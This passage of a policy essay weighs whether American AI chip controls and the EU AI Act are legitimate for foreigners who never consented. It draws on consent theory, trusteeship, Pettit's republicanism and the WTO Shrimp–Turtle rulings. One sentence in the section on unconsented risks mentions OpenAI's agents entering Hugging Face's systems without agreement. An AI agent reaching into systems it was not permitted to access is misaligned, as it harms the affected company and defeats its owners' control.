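| Buy chips on licence terms | 6 | Not needed | Yes |
| Do without them | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company's position is worth 10 points before the rule, 6 under the rule with a licence, and 2 under the rule without chips. The company applies for a licence once the rule is in force. An American official can truthfully say that the licence leaves the company 4 points better off than refusing, though the company is still 4 points worse off than before the rule. Its application shows that it prefers the licence to having no chips, but doesn't show whether it accepts the rule.

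Gruber (2009) develops the theory in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, with the European monetary regime as his main example. The regime's architects could remove the status quo from the options open to other governments, so the architects' preferences counted for more. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits it with new insights into why states join such institutions but disputes its explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength. The consent argument depends only on the insights about why states join.

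Trade law offers an even closer parallel. Buchanan and Keohane cite a study of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, which found that poor countries consented to the new rules only in name because their alternatives were so unattractive. The United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO) and withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that stayed out would have lost its treaty rights in the two largest markets.

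Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, borrow a comparison from the law professor Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to a computer user clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms. A government that wants advanced AI chips is in much the same position, since American companies design nearly all of them.

Gruber's argument is limited, though, because a shop that closes also removes an option from its customers without wronging them. BIS wronged the Thai company only if the company had a claim to the old arrangement. The company had no obvious claim to chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped from an American supplier. It has a much better claim to keep using chips it bought lawfully, and the November rule on rented computing power restricts that use too. The consent objection is therefore stronger against controls on a foreign company's own property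 than against controls on new exports.

### Risks that nobody accepted

Another defence is that although the rules limit people without their consent, dangerous AI also puts people at risk without their consent. Nobody in Nairobi agreed to the risks of a model trained in California or Hangzhou, and Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that spread evenly, about 96% of the victims would live in other countries. Anyone who objects to the rules because people did not consent to them must also take into account the risks people did not consent to.

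This defence has force. Someone who takes the keys from a drunk driver does not need the agreement of the driver or of every pedestrian on the road. Nobody can ask for consent to every risk, since lorries, power stations and chemical plants all endanger strangers. If consent is too strict a test for risks, it is probably too strict for limits on risks. People can reasonably ask instead for a justification that takes their interests into account.

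The defence also covers only rules that reduce the danger to people who had no say in them. American chip controls may do this by slowing some Chinese developers, but they do not limit the models that American companies train at home. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 removed tools that foreign companies used to defend their systems, while comparable models stayed on sale. The AI Act's testing duties fit the defence better because a model that is safer in Europe is usually safer elsewhere too.

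A protective purpose does not justify conditions that serve the imposing country's own commercial interests, such as the condition that puts American buyers of H200s first.

### Krisch on the decay of consent

Governments were acting without each other's consent long before they worried about AI. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that treaties and formal international law still largely depend on consent, but that governments increasingly bypass them through informal and unilateral action, in which consent matters less and strong states often dominate. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, writes standards against terrorism financing. About 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them, partly because foreign banks become wary of countries the task force blacklists.

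Krisch explains the pressure to act alone by distinguishing types of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, finds these distinctions useful for judging when action without consent makes sense.

- With a single-best-effort good, one contributor can supply everybody. A security team that finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a fix is an example.
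- With an aggregate-effort good, the total matters, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
- With a weakest-link good, the least careful participant sets the level for everyone, as when a flood comes through the lowest part of a dyke.

Protection against dangerous open models is mostly a weakest-link good, because once one developer publishes the weights of such a model, everyone else's caution matters much less. The US government cannot provide this protection alone, since it does not decide what Chinese companies publish. China's agreement is therefore a practical necessity here, whether or not consent is morally required.

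Ginsburg adds that if two large countries cut their emissions, factories may move to places with weaker rules. Similarly, when Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, demand moved to data centres in Southeast Asia. Each such shift gives a regulator a reason to extend the rule to another country, which helps explain how a control aimed at China came to cover a hospital in Bangkok that has never had a Chinese customer.

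Krisch fears that this leaves most states with less control. Benvenisti and Downs doubt that those states had much control to begin with. In their view, consent never restrained the strongest states much and often just formalized weaker states' submission to them. They suspect that open unilateral action may protect weak states better, because it forces powerful governments to answer critics and give reasons.

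The AI cases support them only in part. After the June shutdown, officials did have to give reasons, but mainly to Americans. Members of Congress could demand evidence and question the head of BIS, whom no foreign parliament could summon.

Benvenisti and Downs also warn against assuming that the trend will continue. They argue that a declining power has reason to write its advantages into formal treaties while it still can. If Huawei's chips improve enough, Washington may want a treaty on computing power, and other states could then ask for more in return.

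### States as trustees for foreigners

The law professor Eyal Benvenisti argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that governments owe something to foreigners even without a treaty. He gives three reasons. Peoples cannot really govern themselves if decisions made elsewhere shape their lives. Governments must recognise the equal moral worth of everyone, so they have to justify treating foreigners differently. Because the earth belongs to all, a state must also explain its exclusive use of one part of it.

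The duties he derives from this are modest. A government can still put its own citizens first, but it must take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected by its policies a voice in its decisions, and accommodate their interests where this involves no loss to itself. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss.

Benvenisti says his idea limits powerful states and gives them no permission to intervene elsewhere. An American official therefore could not cite it to justify regulating data centres in Johor for the good of Malaysians. But it would require Washington to consider Kenyans when deciding what American developers may release, and Beijing to do the same before a Chinese company publishes a powerful open model.

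The test of costless accommodation is harder to apply than it looks. Extending the November rule's exemption for American-owned data centres to equally secure Malaysian ones would seem not to weaken American security. BIS could answer that it can punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one, but a security deposit or regular inspections might make up for much of that difference.

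In *Comment on Eyal Benvenisti, Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden is sympathetic to duties across borders but finds Benvenisti's justification for them weak. He argues that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, so readers cannot tell what follows from it. He finds no solid historical evidence that humanity ever authorised states to hold their territory. He also objects that the duties would cover almost every government decision that might harm someone abroad, not only human rights abuses.

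McCrudden worries most about weak states. The duties of trusteeship apply equally to all states, so Haiti and the United States would owe each other the same consideration, and he suspects this could bring back a kind of colonial paternalism. Trusteeship would give Washington moral language for demanding that other countries help enforce its chip rules. Benvenisti would answer that having to listen to Americans does not mean having to obey them.

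McCrudden suggests that enlightened self-interest and promises could support much of what Benvenisti wants. Self-interest gives Washington a reason to consult Thailand and Malaysia, because it needs their customs officers to trace diverted chips, but little reason to consult Kenya, which has few chips to trace. The choice of theory therefore matters most for the states with the least to offer Washington.

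Benvenisti's idea has since gained some official support from the International Court of Justice, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) reads the opinion as rejecting a purely domestic view of a state's responsibilities. But the court was writing about future generations, and its advisory opinions do not bind states.

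Kumm (2016), another law professor, argues that each state should have the first say on what counts as a policy problem at home and how to respond, unless there are good reasons for international law to step in. Malaysia would then have the first say about data centres in Johor. A danger that crosses borders is surely a good reason for international law to set common rules, but it does not show that one foreign government should write them.

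### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy between state consent and full democracy. They separate an institution's right to rule from people's belief that it has that right. China's protests are evidence about belief, but they don't settle whether BIS has the right. Neither does the silence of a government that depends on American chips.

One argument against using state consent as the test is that many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so their signatures cannot make an institution legitimate for the people they govern. By this argument, the Emirati or Saudi government's consent to the Gulf chip deals is weak evidence of what residents would accept.

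Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy is less demanding than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. An institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, it must do its job better than the feasible alternatives, and it should live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It must also disclose enough for outsiders to examine and challenge what it does. The standard does not require, at least for now, that everyone affected take part.

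This standard is useful for judging unilateral rules because it compares them with the feasible alternatives. There is no treaty on frontier AI, so a defender of the American controls can say that they are better than nothing. But the same controls without the exemption for American companies are also feasible, so BIS has to show why its version is better than that one too.

Whether BIS acts on its stated aims also matters. A Malaysian operator could reasonably doubt that BIS relied on the same estimate of the danger when it tightly limited renting chips to Chinese customers and when it approved large numbers of H200s for Alibaba.

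Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the WTO, which need the consent of states for their design and main decisions and seldom use coercion themselves. BIS has no foreign members, and its rules carry criminal penalties. If the standard is fair for the WTO, outsiders should expect BIS to meet at least that standard.

Legitimacy in this sense also gives people a reason to follow a rule whether or not they think it is good, just as club members have a reason to follow the club's rules once they have agreed to them. A Malaysian company has no such reason to follow the rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, but it may still have good reason to respect a limit that really prevents harm. A unilateral rule can therefore deserve support on its merits even if the government that issued it has no general right to rule those it affects.

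### Pettit on arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit is more concerned with power than with agreement. In his republican theory, a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do, as with a slave who has a kind master. Pettit (2016) extends this to peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, arguing that they should not be dominated by other states, international agencies or multinational corporations.

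In his chapter *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares three accounts that base a state's legitimacy on the will of its people. He concludes that only control over the state protects them from domination. Consent does not protect them, because a person can agree to an arrangement and then be at the mercy of whoever runs it.

The UAE negotiated its terms, but BIS can still change them on its own. Brazil negotiated nothing under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, yet a Brazilian company could have cited its country's published allowance to an official. On Pettit's theory, the UAE's deal is more arbitrary in that respect, even though the UAE consented to it.

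Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes two remedies for domination. The weaker party can gain enough power to defend itself, or rules can constrain the stronger one. China has pursued the first with its own chips and its control of rare earths. Few other states could do the same, so their realistic hope is a set of rules that the powerful state also has to follow.

However, the theory does not support simply ending the controls. If BIS withdrew them all, Kenya would still depend on decisions by Nvidia, OpenAI and a few other companies, and Pettit counts companies among the possible dominators. For example, Kenyans cannot stop OpenAI from loosening its safety framework.

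### The Shrimp–Turtle rulings

Trade judges have already had to decide when one state may set conditions that others did not accept. In 1989 the United States passed a law against importing shrimp from countries whose fishing methods drowned sea turtles. Boats could meet the standard by fitting their nets with a turtle excluder device, a grid with an opening that lets turtles escape.

The United States first applied the law to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean and gave them three years to adapt. After an American court ordered a worldwide ban, Asian exporters had about four months to adapt, until May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

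In October 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that protecting turtles was a proper aim and that the animals, which migrate through American waters, had a sufficient connection with the United States. It also observed that conditions on market access set by one country alone are to some degree common among the measures covered by trade law's general exceptions. The four countries' lack of consent was therefore not enough to defeat the law. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the law.

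- **Negotiation.** Washington had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas and reached a regional agreement on turtles. It had made no comparable effort with the four Asian countries before it banned their shrimp. The Appellate Body counted this as unjustifiable discrimination.
- **Rigidity.** American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and did not ask whether another method would suit local conditions.
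- **Country-wide bans.** The ban covered shrimp from boats that used the devices if their country lacked American approval.
- **Unequal help.** The Caribbean countries got more time and more assistance with the technology.
- **Procedure.** A country seeking approval got no formal hearing, no written reasons if it failed and no right of appeal.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it applied the law. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, offered technical help and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that Washington had to reach an agreement before it could ban imports. In October 2001 the Appellate Body disagreed, because requiring an agreement would let any country in the talks veto the measure by refusing to sign. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, comparable to those Washington had made in the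 Americas, were enough.

Under this precedent, a state may set a condition alone, but it must try to negotiate with all the affected countries on similar terms and accept other methods that work equally well. Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017), in *The Law of Strangers*, find regard for outsiders throughout the WTO's dispute settlement since 1995, so the approach extends beyond this case. Malaysia nevertheless lost, and had to meet American conditions to sell its shrimp in the United States.

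The shrimp-turtle rulings concern imports, but they also work as a standard of fairness for the November 2026 chip rule, which is a close parallel. Washington spent months negotiating with the UAE over chips, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil received a licence requirement and could comment only after it took effect. Unless Washington made them similar offers in private, this looks much like the unequal negotiation that the Appellate Body condemned. The Thai hospital needs a licence only because of its country, just as shrimp caught with the turtle device was barred only because of the country it came from.

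The AI Act does better on both points. It doesn't require foreign governments to pass laws, and a provider that rejects the Code of Practice can show compliance another way. The EU didn't negotiate the Act with non-member countries, but it treated them all alike in this respect.

Neither comparison is likely to lead to a ruling. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

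### Six tests for two rules

Benvenisti, Buchanan and Keohane, Pettit, and the Appellate Body start from different ideas but make similar demands of regulators. The table applies six tests that combine these demands to the November 2026 rule on renting AI chips and to the EU's rules for the most capable models.

| Test | American rule on rented chips | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
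| Does the regulator give reasons? | In part. BIS cites diversion and Chinese training runs, but has not justified the size of its limit | Mostly. The Act explains its aims, and EU law requires reasons for decisions against companies |
| Does it give notice? | Little. The rule took effect at once, with 90 days for existing operators | Yes. Providers had a year to prepare, and enforcement began a year after that |
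| Does it hear those affected? | Only after the rule took effect | Companies, yes. People outside the EU have no formal say about a particular model |
| Does it treat like cases alike? | No. American-owned data centres can avoid the country-based licence | Mostly. French and American providers have the same duties |
| Can they appeal? | Hardly. American law exempts BIS from most ordinary court challenges | Companies can sue in EU courts |
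| Do they benefit? | Uncertain | Somewhat, where a safeguard applies to the whole model |

BIS has a fair excuse for not giving advance notice. If it had announced the rule six months early, Chinese companies could have rented as many chips as possible in the meantime. But this explains only why the rule began suddenly, not why BIS limits appeals or favours American companies, and BIS could have held hearings soon after the rule began. The June letter to Anthropic would have done worse than the November rule on nearly every test, since Anthropic learned of it only when it arrived.

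Foreign governments may also find it easier to appeal against EU rules than against American ones. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice let Venezuela challenge European limits on exports of police and surveillance equipment to the country, although Venezuela later lost the case. Challenging the AI Act would be much harder, because a state would have to show that the Act concerned it individually. A Malaysian minister who objected to the American rule could mainly use diplomacy or submit a public comment.

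Equal duties can still burden small foreign firms more than other firms. The EU also finds it easier to be fair because it asks for less. Letting each company propose its own acceptable level of risk angers fewer governments than blocking shipments does.

The benefit test is the hardest to apply, because nobody has measured how much either rule reduces the danger. The American rule may make Malaysians a little safer by slowing some Chinese developers, but it could also push investors out of Malaysia. The EU's rules may give Kenyans a better-tested model, though they do not clearly cover a danger confined to Kenya. Without the company's safety report, Kenya's government cannot check whether the company considered Kenyans.
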